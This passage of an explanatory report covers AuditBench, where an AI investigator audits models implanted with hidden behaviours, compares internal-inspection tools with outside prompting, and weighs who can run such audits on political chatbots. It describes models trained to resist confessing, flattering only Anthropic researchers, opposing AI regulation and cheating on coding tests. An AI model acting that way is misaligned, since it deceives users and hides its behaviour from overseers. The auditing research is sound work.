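Five internal tools did less well. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

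The model that opposed AI regulation shows how access to a model's internals can help. In one version of this model, the investigator exposed the behaviour in one run out of 16 using conversation alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a tool that breaks activations down into features, which pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with another internal tool that describes activations in words. But with either text completion or prefilling, it succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so all these figures may be too high.

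In another behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped to find this. User sampling, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The same method might expose a chatbot tuned to flatter one party's supporters, though AuditBench did not test that case.

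These results do not show that internal inspection is generally weaker, because the investigator was a small model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case, an internal tool found features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. On the other hand, the researchers implanted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer internal traces than a company's ordinary training does.

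The "outside" access also went beyond what most political monitors have. Chatbot apps don't let users write the start of an answer or remove the chat format, and companies decide whether their APIs allow it, so the fair comparison for most monitors is with conversation alone. Even so, AuditBench suggests that when a fixed question set raises a suspicion, having an AI investigator try many varied prompts may be more productive than repeating the set.

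### What each approach can detect

| Type of change | Testing the service from outside | Inspecting the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Detects the effect if the questions touch on it, but cannot show what changed in the model | Comparing the files settles whether the weights changed; readings can suggest which traits moved, subject to confirmation from answers |
| System prompt | Detects the effect, because every answer in the app passes through the prompt | Finds nothing in the weights; activations show the effect only if the inspector runs the model with the deployed prompt |
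| Search | Detects the effect, and comparison with search off can isolate it | Finds nothing in the weights; activations show the effect only if the inspector supplies the retrieved pages |
| Narrow conditional tuning | Misses it unless a test meets the condition | May reveal an unexpected feature, but did no better than the best outside tools in AuditBench |
| Intent | Cannot establish it | Cannot establish it |

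The rows on system prompts and search give the strongest reason to keep testing from outside. Grok's February 2025 instruction about critics of Musk and Trump was text in the system prompt, so comparing Grok's weights before and after would have shown no difference. A monitor who asked Grok about misinformation on X could have seen the effect, whichever part of the service caused it.

Such instructions change a model's activations. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) instructed models to adopt liberal or conservative viewpoints and examined how they represented 10,000 common English words. The instructions reorganised the representations, and consistent patterns appeared from about halfway through the layers. An inspector who leaves out the company's current system prompt is therefore studying the model in a different state from the one users interact with.

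Weights and activations hold only the results of training, so inspecting them does not show what a model's developers intended. Questioning an altered model doesn't help either. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A chatbot's confession under such steering would not be good evidence of its developers' intent.

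### Who has the necessary access

Anyone with suitable hardware and enough storage can inspect an open model. Tam's recordings from one small model took up about 6.6 terabytes. Companies keep the weights of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and Kaplan notes that outside evaluators don't have access to these models' internals. The US government's purchasing memo also discourages agencies from demanding weights. The experiments on political directions described above and AuditBench all used open models, so their methods remain unproven on the chatbots that most people use.

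Company staff can run two kinds of test that no outside monitor can, and neither requires reading the model's activations. If they have kept the weights of a retired version, they can run it again and ask it new questions. If they have also kept the old system prompts, they can try each combination of model and prompt to find out whether the model or the prompt changed the answers.

Evaluators from outside organisations may soon work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed itself to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. It is unclear whether these evaluators would be able to read weights or record activations. The proposal is also about the pace of AI development, so political stance may fall outside the evaluators'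 remit.

To investigate a claimed political shift, outside evaluators would need to run both versions of the model with the system prompt and search settings that users had at the time, and be free to publish what they found. They could do much of this without a copy of the weights. The company could run the evaluators' code on its own servers and return only the answers and internal readings, if the evaluators could confirm which versions it had used.
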